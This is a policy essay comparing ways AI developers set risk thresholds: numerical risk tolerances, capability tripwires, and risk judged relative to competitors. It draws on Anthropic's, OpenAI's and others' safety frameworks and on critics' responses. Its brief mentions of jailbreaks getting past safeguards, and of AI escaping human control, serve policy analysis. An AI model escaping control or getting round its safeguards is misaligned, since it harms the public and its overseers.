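A common unit of risk would let a developer compare its thresholds in different areas. Suppose its biological threshold implies a 0.1% yearly risk of severe harm, and its cyber threshold implies a 0.001% yearly risk of equally severe harm. Halving the biological risk would prevent fifty times as much expected harm as eliminating the cyber risk, but the developer might spend equally on both because the two thresholds sound equally strict. Koessler and colleagues concede that a developer could discover this mismatch from risk estimates alone, so the argument supports estimating risk more than it supports committing to a limit.

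One argument for setting a risk limit in advance is that a company that has just paid to train a model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable. If it estimates the risk at 0.05% a year and has no limit, it can call that low and release the model. If it has already published a limit of 0.01% a year, it has to reduce the risk, break its promise or openly change the limit. For similar reasons, Campos and colleagues want developers to do most of their risk management work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date.

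A published number would also make it easier to see when a company relaxes its standards. Raising the tolerance from 0.01% to 0.05%, for example, would be a fivefold relaxation. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers could see that its promises had changed, but had no figures to calculate how much more risk it might accept. Campos and colleagues worry that without a defined tolerance, risk can keep rising while safeguards become less adequate.

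Stating a risk tolerance first works only if the definitions of severity and baseline behind the number stay fixed, so outsiders would have to track those definitions as closely as the number itself.

Koessler and colleagues add that a limit on risk stays useful longer than a list of required safeguards, because developers can adopt better methods without a change in the rules. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when not tied to concrete scenarios of harm.

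Stating a risk tolerance first doesn't require a number for every danger. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) recommend numerical limits where researchers can model the risk, carefully chosen scenarios where the estimates would be too uncertain, and capability thresholds only where scenarios don't work either. They think cyberattacks suit numerical limits because organisations already record incidents and minor AI-enabled attacks will probably come before major ones. The severity of a loss of control over AI is much harder to estimate.

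### Would developers produce estimates that fit the limit?

Koessler and colleagues recognise that a limit gives companies a reason to underestimate risk. Risk estimates rely heavily on judgement, so a company can often get the answer it wants and make it look rigorous. In the invented biological example, the yearly risk ranged from 0.01% to 1% depending on how many of the people newly able to attack would do so. A company with a limit of 0.1% could pass or fail depending on its assumption, and outsiders would struggle to prove the assumption wrong.

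As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring a pathogen, while another estimates how much it helps with releasing it. This makes it harder to aim for a particular total, because each assessor sees only one part. But it does little to correct a bias that all the assessors share. If five assessors each estimate their step at 80% of its true probability, multiplying their estimates gives about a third of the true overall probability.

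They also suggest that companies use more external assessors, and that regulators check the estimates or produce their own. Caputo and colleagues propose that public bodies such as AI safety institutes supply information about the wider threat. This seems the most promising remedy, because governments have intelligence on how many people want to carry out such attacks. It would also stop a company from choosing that assumption for itself.

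Capability thresholds create a similar temptation, because a developer that wants to stay below one can test its model with weak prompts or too few tools. But outsiders can usually repeat a capability test more easily than an estimate of how many terrorists exist. The objection is therefore strong when companies set the limit, estimate the risk and check the result themselves, and much weaker when outsiders supply some of the inputs and can examine the rest.

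### Weighing deaths against benefits

Choosing a tolerance requires deciding how much expected harm the benefits of AI can justify. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) notes that people still do not widely agree on criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable. Koessler and colleagues list three further difficulties: how to compare unlike harms and benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these estimates are uncertain.

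Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. Company revenue is a poor measure of the benefits because it may not reflect fundamental scientific advances. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count, but they also think researchers can't yet measure them well enough to compare them with risks.

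Raman and colleagues take a harder line, calling intolerable risks "absolute" and saying no benefit could justify failing to make every reasonable effort to avoid them. But someone still has to weigh benefits when deciding where intolerable risk begins. Raman and colleagues also want regulators to give guidance on weighing benefits against risks that are substantial but not intolerable.

The main reply is that companies already make this trade-off whenever they release a powerful model. Koessler and colleagues argue that the discussion should start early because the trade-off is difficult. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, found that government agencies make similar decisions about other dangerous technologies.

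Reasonable people could disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose that a model would save 200 lives a year through better medicine, but might cause a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people. If every death counts equally, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the yearly probability of catastrophe is below 0.2%. Someone who gives ten times as much weight to deaths in a catastrophe, because a society may not recover from one, would accept only 0.02%. If a company estimates the yearly risk at 0.1% and releases the model, its decision is acceptable on the first view but not on the second. Publishing its risk tolerance would at least let people who hold the second view know that they had grounds to object.

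## The case for capability thresholds without a stated probability

The main objection to stating a risk tolerance is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks well enough for the number to mean much. People who take this view want developers to base their commitments on something they can test, such as what a model can do, rather than on a probability that would be largely a guess.

### Why a number could mislead

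The AI industry has made this case through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Forum accepts that risk limits work in aviation, where regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has no such history and may fail in new ways. Its effects also depend on how people and institutions respond to it, which is hard to model.

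Four months later, the Forum added to this argument in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Nuclear engineers can often base their estimates on how frequently components have broken, while numerical estimates for AI often come from asking experts. Aviation safety deals mainly with accidents, while AI frameworks focus more on misuse. Misuse is harder to estimate than accidents because attackers can respond to a safety analysis by switching to a method it overlooked.

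Even with perfect estimates, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The Forum thinks this decision needs a public discussion among many parties, and that a company would pre-empt that discussion by choosing a limit alone. Copying a limit from another industry wouldn't help much, because a developer could find a precedent for a fairly lax one or an extremely strict one. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

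At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought AI developers together with people from the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. The OECD's account of the meeting warns of "quantification bias", which can hide the value judgements behind a probability. A reader might take a limit of 0.01% for an engineering result, even though someone chose it by weighing deaths against benefits.

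Some people at the meeting also objected that the nuclear industry was still new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This is a good reply to the claim that limits must wait for a long record of accidents, but a weaker reply to the point about misuse. Engineers can test a reactor's parts one at a time, but no similar test shows how many people would use a new ability to attack others.

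In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI found it difficult to turn test results into "a meaningfully calibrated threshold for risk". It gave 100 people research tasks about making biological threats, let half of them use GPT-4, and had experts score the answers out of ten. OpenAI treated a score of eight as the threshold for concern and also tried other cut-offs. But the danger from better information depends on things the test did not measure, such as access to a laboratory. That access may become easier, so the same score could mean a different level of risk a few years later.

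### What experts thought in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts how thresholds should work. In autumn 2024, they invited 379 people from the OECD's expert network, research institutions and AI companies. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

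The most popular statement, averaging 1.56, was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. This favours capability thresholds, since outsiders with access to a model can run their own tests. The least popular statement, averaging −1.43, was that AI companies alone should set thresholds. Almost a third of participants neither agreed nor disagreed that thresholds should be numerical, the largest neutral share for any statement.

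Participants from outside the private sector leaned towards basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, averaging 0.70, while those from the private sector were close to neutral, averaging −0.08. Only about 25 participants worked in the private sector, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

One explanation is that people in companies know better than others how unreliable risk estimates are. But they were also less inclined to agree that the limitations of capability tests make capability thresholds hard to use, so they weren't simply more sceptical of measurement. They may have more experience with these tests, or prefer the type of threshold their employers already use.

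The survey gives only limited support to either side. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are.

### Thresholds as tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of capability thresholds in 2023, gives the fullest account of how they can work without a probability of catastrophe. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), he describes commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays release or further development. When a model reaches capability X, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, the developer must take more care, whatever the estimated probability of catastrophe.

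His main example is a model that can advise someone with a college education but no relevant expertise on making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The model reaches the tripwire if it gives this person a "substantial chance" of success. He suggests this might mean more than 10%, for someone with perhaps $50,000 and six months. This is a probability, but it concerns a single attempt, so experiments can provide evidence about it. The figure doesn't account for how many people would try, which is one of the hardest parts of estimating the risk of catastrophe.

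Karnofsky argues that people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still accept the same commitment. People who think such AI is close can expect the commitment to require safeguards soon, while people who think it is far off can expect it to require little more than testing.

A tripwire also gives testers a clear target. It would be unacceptable to run the ideal experiment, in which novices try to make and release a real weapon with and without the model. Developers can instead give people laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless organism, or check whether the model answers novices' questions as well as a human expert would. The option that takes the least effort is to test the model on questions that are easier than the real task. If the model does badly on these, it probably can't do the real task either.

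Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that a developer could practically run. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but the developer would have no better test to show this, so he argues that it should assume a strong possibility that the model has reached the tripwire.

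OpenAI also described its 2024 test as a tripwire, and noted that researchers normally try to avoid false alarms, but that a missed effect may do much more harm when testing for danger. Suppose a developer compares two groups of 25 people, and access to the model raises the true success rate from 20% to 40%. A conventional significance test would miss this effect about two-thirds of the time. If the developer acted on any observed increase, it would miss the effect only about 8% of the time, but it would raise a false alarm in more than 40% of tests of a model that gave no help. The choice between these rules partly determines *m*, the probability that the developer's tests miss a dangerous model.

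Karnofsky does not claim that tripwires are enough to make AI safe. He doubts that voluntary commitments alone will keep risks low, and thinks testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has financial exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Precaution in practice

When tests can't rule out a dangerous capability, a developer can apply the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was meant to withstand sophisticated attackers without state backing. In *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, Anthropic explains that the policy required stronger safeguards for any model that had reached a threshold or that Anthropic had not yet found to be "sufficiently far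 below" it.

Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections, but applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. They included programs that check prompts and answers for help with weapons, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's files, which makes it harder to steal a large model unnoticed.

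This was possible because Anthropic had prepared early. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began implementing the standard because it expected upcoming models to come closer to the threshold, although its latest model at the time did not need it.

OpenAI took a similar approach. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported in June that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" threshold in biology. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July and treated it as "High", although the *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" despite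 the uncertainty. OpenAI later took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model.

The earlier invented example shows how much this can reduce the accepted risk. In that example, safeguards cut the stronger model's risk to a tenth, but a 10% chance that the tests would miss the model crossing the threshold raised the accepted risk to 0.057% a year. If the developer instead applies safeguards unless it is confident that a model is below the threshold, and this cuts the chance of a miss to 1%, the accepted risk falls to about 0.033% a year.

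The precaution also covers models just below the threshold. The weaker model in the example added a risk of 0.09% a year, and the developer accepted all of it. If the developer can't tell which side of the threshold this model is on, it now applies the safeguards, and the risk falls to 0.009%. In effect, the developer has lowered its threshold to the point where its tests can no longer rule out that a model has crossed the published one. The *r(T)* calculated from the published wording would then overstate the risk the developer accepts from models below the threshold.

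Precaution helps only if the developer recognises its uncertainty. If poor prompting during testing makes a dangerous model look clearly harmless, the developer will still release it without extra safeguards. The safeguards can also block legitimate questions, and they may not stop every jailbreak. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 safeguards to stop "universal" jailbreaks, which repeatedly extract long chains of dangerous information, but not narrower ones.

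A rule based on "sufficiently far below" also requires some idea of how likely the model is to have crossed the threshold. Two developers could both describe their approach as precautionary even if one applied safeguards when it saw a 5% chance of this and the other waited until it saw a 30% chance.

### Can a developer defend its choice of tripwire?

Where a developer sets a capability threshold determines how much risk it accepts, even if nobody has estimated that risk. A developer that sets its biological threshold at helping novices accepts the risk from models that help only trained biologists. Koessler and colleagues' reply that companies already make the value judgements implicitly applies here too, because omitting the probability doesn't give the decision to the public.

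The tripwire reading is also less useful once a model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the capability that triggers extra safeguards from the standard for deciding whether a model with those safeguards is safe enough to release. A tripwire can supply the trigger. For the release decision, the Forum lists the model's capabilities, the expected effectiveness of the safeguards and society's resilience as considerations, and these are most of the inputs to a risk estimate.

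Informal standards for safeguards can sound stricter than they are. An OpenAI executive said that even "one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient and that the company needed "near perfection" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the figure means one failure per 100,000 dangerous requests, a thousand such requests a year would lead to one failure a century, and a hundred million to a thousand failures a year.

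A developer can give some reasons for its choice of tripwire without stating a probability. It can argue that a stricter tripwire is safer, that good tests exist for the capability it chose, or that this capability removes an important barrier to an attack. But these reasons don't show how strict the tripwire needs to be, because the developer could nearly always choose a stricter one.

Karnofsky reserves tripwires for dangers that may require difficult or expensive safeguards. He points out that if the safeguards were quick and cheap, developers could introduce them as soon as the risk seemed even somewhat plausible. A developer defending its tripwire therefore has to explain why the danger justifies the safeguards at that point and not earlier, which is hard to do without at least a rough idea of how likely the danger is.

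Karnofsky's own method relies on such judgements. He looks for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of more than $100 billion in damage, or a "substantial likelihood" of more than $10 billion. If these phrases meant 1% and 10%, each threat would have an expected cost of at least $1 billion. He and his collaborators also made rough estimates of the damage with and without strong safeguards. The figures in his tripwires are examples that a developer could adjust to its "specific risk tolerance", so he assumes that the developer has one.

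A rough estimate of this kind can be much less precise than a published limit on risk would need to be. Suppose that safeguards and the resulting delay would cost society $1 billion, and that a pandemic would cost $1 trillion. If the developer considers only expected costs, the safeguards are worthwhile if they reduce the probability of a pandemic by more than 0.1 percentage points. The developer doesn't need to know whether the true reduction is one point or five. If it thinks there is only a one in five chance that the model has the dangerous capability, the safeguards would have to reduce the risk from a model with that capability by more than 0.5 points.

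Karnofsky argues that companies aren't waiting for thorough analysis before they build more powerful models, so they shouldn't wait for it before committing to safeguards. That was a good reason to publish rough tripwires in 2024, but it doesn't justify leaving them unexplained indefinitely. The Frontier Model Forum also limits its objection to current methods, and says that risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions once robust estimates are available.

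A rough calculation won't always settle where the tripwire should be. The break-even point of 0.1% is in the middle of the range in the earlier biological example (0.01% to 1% a year), so the developer would still have to decide how cautious to be. If it published the calculation, outsiders could see that its choice depended mainly on how many attackers it expected, and could challenge that assumption.

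## The case for judging each developer by the risk it adds

A company's risk tolerance and tripwires apply only to its own models, but the danger to the public depends on every company's models. If a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, an attacker can use that one, so another company's safeguards may prevent very little harm. Some developers therefore argue that a company should be judged by its added risk, meaning how much it raises the total risk given what others do. On this view, *r(c)* depends on which other models attackers can already use.

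Other industries make similar comparisons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a European transport principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. It also notes that added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. But using a competitor as the baseline is unusual. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

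### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024, Anthropic widened this exception. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its contribution to the risk would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Version 2.2, from May 2025, kept this clause. The promise to keep risk "below acceptable levels" therefore had an exception well before the 2026 rewrite.

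Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry must do to keep catastrophic risk low. For known biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard. For novel weapons, it recommends that developers protect their models roughly to "SL4", a security level meant to stop theft by states. Its own plan promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 measures, which it designed for attackers without state backing. Anthropic could therefore follow its own plan and still fall short of what it recommends for the industry.

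GovAI points out that this reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals lagged behind. It now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules might lead to similar safeguards if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals, but it expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty used to favour keeping the stronger safeguards, and now favours keeping the weaker ones.

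Anthropic's promises about competitors cover three situations. The first two concern models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
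- If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a rival adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi objects that the list omits the most likely situation, in which Anthropic has no significant lead over a strong rival with worse safeguards. Zvi presumes that Anthropic would go ahead if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the list, but doesn't give a level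 of risk at which it would do so.

Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its new Risk Reports when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the company's own contribution is small. If the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers' models, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to encourage regulation. If the decision relies heavily on this argument, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the report.

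These rules require disclosure and extra approval, but they don't cap the absolute risk or the added risk.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to act alone

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

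Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, in its announcement of the new policy, it describes a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

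Companies may also be unable to implement some of the stricter safeguards on their own. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gives pressure on testing as a reason. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have greatly harmed the company with little visible benefit to the public. He felt this pressure himself but doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

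If he is right, a strict rule could allow more risk than a looser one. In the earlier invented example, safeguards leave a tenth of the risk, the tests have a 10% chance of missing the crossing, and the accepted risk is 0.057% a year. If pressure on the testers raised the chance of a miss to 30%, the accepted risk would rise to 0.111%. With a looser standard, where safeguards leave a fifth of the risk but the chance of a miss stays at 10%, it would be 0.084%.

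This supports the rewrite only if looser rules lead to more honest testing. Independent testers could also reduce the pressure, which would let the company keep the stricter standard. Zvi endorses the harsher conclusion that Anthropic's experiment in self-governance has failed, although gracefully, if the company can't trust itself to measure the capabilities that would trigger a pause.

### What other companies allow

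By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI set the most detailed conditions. If another developer releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards in that capability area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

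Google DeepMind allows itself to lower the security of a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft considers how much more a model helps than existing tools do, including models anyone can download. Amazon similarly compares its models with public research and existing tools, which might include other models.

Meta's rule goes further, in that a model reaches the critical threshold only if a given catastrophe scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, the rule means that neither of two equally dangerous models would reach the threshold, because an attacker without access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

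They compare the general problem to the case of a worker who developed a disease after breathing in asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every operator liable.

### How the baseline changes the accepted risk

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers judge a model either against a fixed historical standard or by the risk it adds. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025) describes a similar choice. A "pre-AI" baseline allows only older technology, such as that of 2023, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

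In a hypothetical example, five developers each release four models a year, and each promises never to add more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of catastrophe. Each new model is slightly more dangerous than anything already available and adds the full 0.01 points.

| Releases so far | Time taken | Risk added by the latest release | Total increase since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
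| 1 | Under a month | 0.01 points | 0.01 points |
| 20 | One year | 0.01 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | Five years | 0.01 points | 1 point |

If the developers use a post-AI baseline, they keep the promise with all hundred releases, but nothing caps the total risk, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ziosi and colleagues call this kind of unnoticed rise a "boiling frog" dynamic. If they instead use a 2023 baseline and count the total risk, the first release uses up the whole limit and the second exceeds it.

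If each developer counts only its own models, a fixed baseline doesn't guarantee a safe total either. To hold the whole industry to 0.01 points, someone would have to divide that amount among the developers.

A developer's added risk can also look smallest when the total risk is largest. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that there are only three to ten frontier developers, so each one's added risk should naively be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter on the post disagrees, using an example with three developers. Suppose that each is independently 80% likely to build a dangerous system, and that disaster is 90% likely if at least one does. The risk is then 89.28% with all three developers and 86.4% with any two, so each developer adds only 2.88 percentage points.

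The commenter is right that one developer's added risk can be much smaller than the total, which makes it a poor basis for a safety limit. In the example, each of the three developers could truthfully report that it added less than three percentage points. Those figures add up to less than nine points, although the chance of disaster is almost 90%.

A promise to add little to the risk competitors already pose also isn't the kind of risk tolerance that Stelling and colleagues looked for, because the total risk it permits depends on what the competitors do.

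### When weaker safeguards do add risk

The competitor clauses are based on the assumption that once one dangerous model is available, weakening the safeguards on another changes little. According to Williams and colleagues, this holds for misuse only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

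Suppose several companies have equally capable models, and their safeguards cut the yearly risk from 0.3% to 0.03%. One company then removes its safeguards. If every attacker switches to that company's model, the risk returns to 0.3%, and the other companies could remove their safeguards without adding any risk.

But suppose only half of the attackers switch, while the rest keep using a better-known company's protected model. The total is then 0.165%. If the better-known company also removes its safeguards, the total rises to 0.3%. Its decision adds 0.135 percentage points, as much as the first company's did.

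OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer wouldn't prevent most of this increase. If the better-known company kept safeguards that removed only a tenth of the risk, it would still be the more protective of the two, but the total risk would reach 0.285%. The condition that the change must not "meaningfully" increase overall risk is more important, and OpenAI would have to decide what counts as a meaningful increase.

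The assumption is weaker still for other kinds of harm. If one model carries a 1% chance of a loss of control, a second could double that chance, and the two might amplify each other's harmful behaviour. Harm from bad medical advice also grows with the number of people who use unsafe models. A rival's carelessness is therefore a much better excuse for accepting a risk of misuse than for accepting a risk of accidents or loss of control.

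Companies also struggle to judge their rivals' models. Anthropic was unsure how to judge its own model, Claude Opus 4, and a competitor would have had less information. Rivals may also keep some of their safeguards secret. A company that overestimates a rival's capabilities or underestimates the rival's safeguards will be too quick to weaken its own safeguards, and commercial pressure encourages both mistakes.

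### Would rivals show restraint in return?

Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might each act recklessly because they expect the others to. *Marginal risk is BS* calls reasoning from added risk "anti-cooperative" because developers should be coordinating to avoid building systems with unacceptable risks, and treating a rival's recklessness as fixed makes this harder. If one company's decision to weaken its safeguards leads a second to do the same, the first company's added risk should include the risk from the second's response.

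Karnofsky doubts that rivals would hold back if one company did. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but both would be better off cooperating. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. He wouldn't want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, but he doesn't want the company to commit to pausing regardless of what others do.

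The disagreement is partly about a careful company's indirect effects. Suppose its rivals' models create a risk of 0.3% a year and its own models directly add 0.003 percentage points. If the company's research and example reduce the rivals' risk by more than 1%, its presence lowers the total risk. If competition from the company makes the rivals hurry and raises their risk by 1%, its total contribution is twice the direct figure. These effects are much harder to estimate than a model is to test, and a company that wants to keep selling its models has an obvious reason to believe that it lowers the total risk.

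GovAI researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund had mixed views of Anthropic's rewrite. They were at first "rather negative", mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They still think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worry that competitors will copy the weaker promises without the new reports, and that those reports rely largely on Anthropic's assessment of itself.

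Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, but this would have given it a reason to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

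This is a good argument against keeping an empty promise, but it doesn't show that the risk Anthropic now accepts is reasonable. Williams and Freund add that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation. Anthropic writes in its current policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

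## The case that this risk is not a company's to accept

Anthropic would like third parties to judge developers' safety arguments. Its harshest critics go further and argue that a private company has no right to choose how much catastrophic risk the public bears, even if the risk is low. They usually also argue that the risk is far too high. Either claim could be true without the other, since a government could knowingly license a 1% risk, and a company could impose a one-in-a-million risk on people who never agreed to it.

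### The critics' case

People who think flying is too dangerous can choose not to fly, but they can't opt out of a pandemic that a model helped to start. Koessler and colleagues list the consent of the people affected as one basis for accepting a risk, and a company that releases a model worldwide has no way to get that consent.

The company's owners also bear only part of the possible loss. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Suppose a company worth that much earns $5 billion a year from releasing a model that has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the owners can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion a year. The release is profitable for them, but it leaves the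 world worse off unless other people gain more than $5 billion a year from the model.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 paper by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviews the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and makes a detailed case against them. The three are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, but they wrote for themselves and not for MIRI as a whole. They think a framework should estimate the total risk that a company's approach poses to society, and require the company to halt it if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. To make that estimate, the company would need to know how likely it is to overlook a dangerous capability, miss one in testing, or lack an adequate safeguard, and how much risk would remain after it had applied every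 safeguard available.

None of the five frameworks stated an acceptable level of residual risk or described a process for estimating probabilities. Collman and colleagues want a framework to refer to a process that produces estimates, both for known dangers and for those nobody has thought of yet. They don't insist on a number in the framework itself, since estimates should change as knowledge improves.

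Capability thresholds cover only the dangers that a company has listed. In an invented example, the listed dangers carry a yearly risk of 0.05% and everything else carries 0.5%. If the company halves the risk from the listed dangers by improving its thresholds and safeguards, the total falls only from 0.55% to 0.525%. An outsider who estimated the accepted risk from the thresholds alone would miss most of that total.

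Collman and colleagues give the example of highly persuasive AI. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 made no commitments about it because the company did not yet understand the capability well enough. The same policy promised a compelling case that no threat outside Anthropic's tests posed a substantial risk. They argue that evidence that the risk from persuasion was below some percentage would be a good reason to leave it out, but that a lack of understanding is not. Oil companies, by contrast, assume they have missed something, so they investigate accidents and near misses to find unrecorded risks. Their managers must either sign off on each recorded risk or have a plan to reduce it.

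The critique is less convincing about motives. Collman and colleagues suspect that companies avoid making an honest estimate because it would show an unacceptable risk. But companies might avoid it because they think such estimates are worthless, as the Frontier Model Forum's arguments suggest. Collman and colleagues expect an honest estimate to be high because they believe disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. Parts of their review are out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their frameworks and now write about estimating risk, but its central finding still agrees with that of Stelling and colleagues.

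### The November 2026 statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also accuses Anthropic of courting investors with its reputation for safety, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject the company's attempt to amass power "in the name of the greater good". More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

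The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, but they all object to who decides. They include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, described the danger as a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

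The statement is therefore better evidence about legitimacy than about the level of risk. It gives no probability of disaster and proposes no limit. Its charge about safety pledges is broadly right, since Anthropic did drop its promise to pause even if its rivals did not, but "quietly" is unfair because the company announced the change and explained it at length. The statement also acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. It singles out Anthropic because of how the company presents itself, not because its models are more dangerous.

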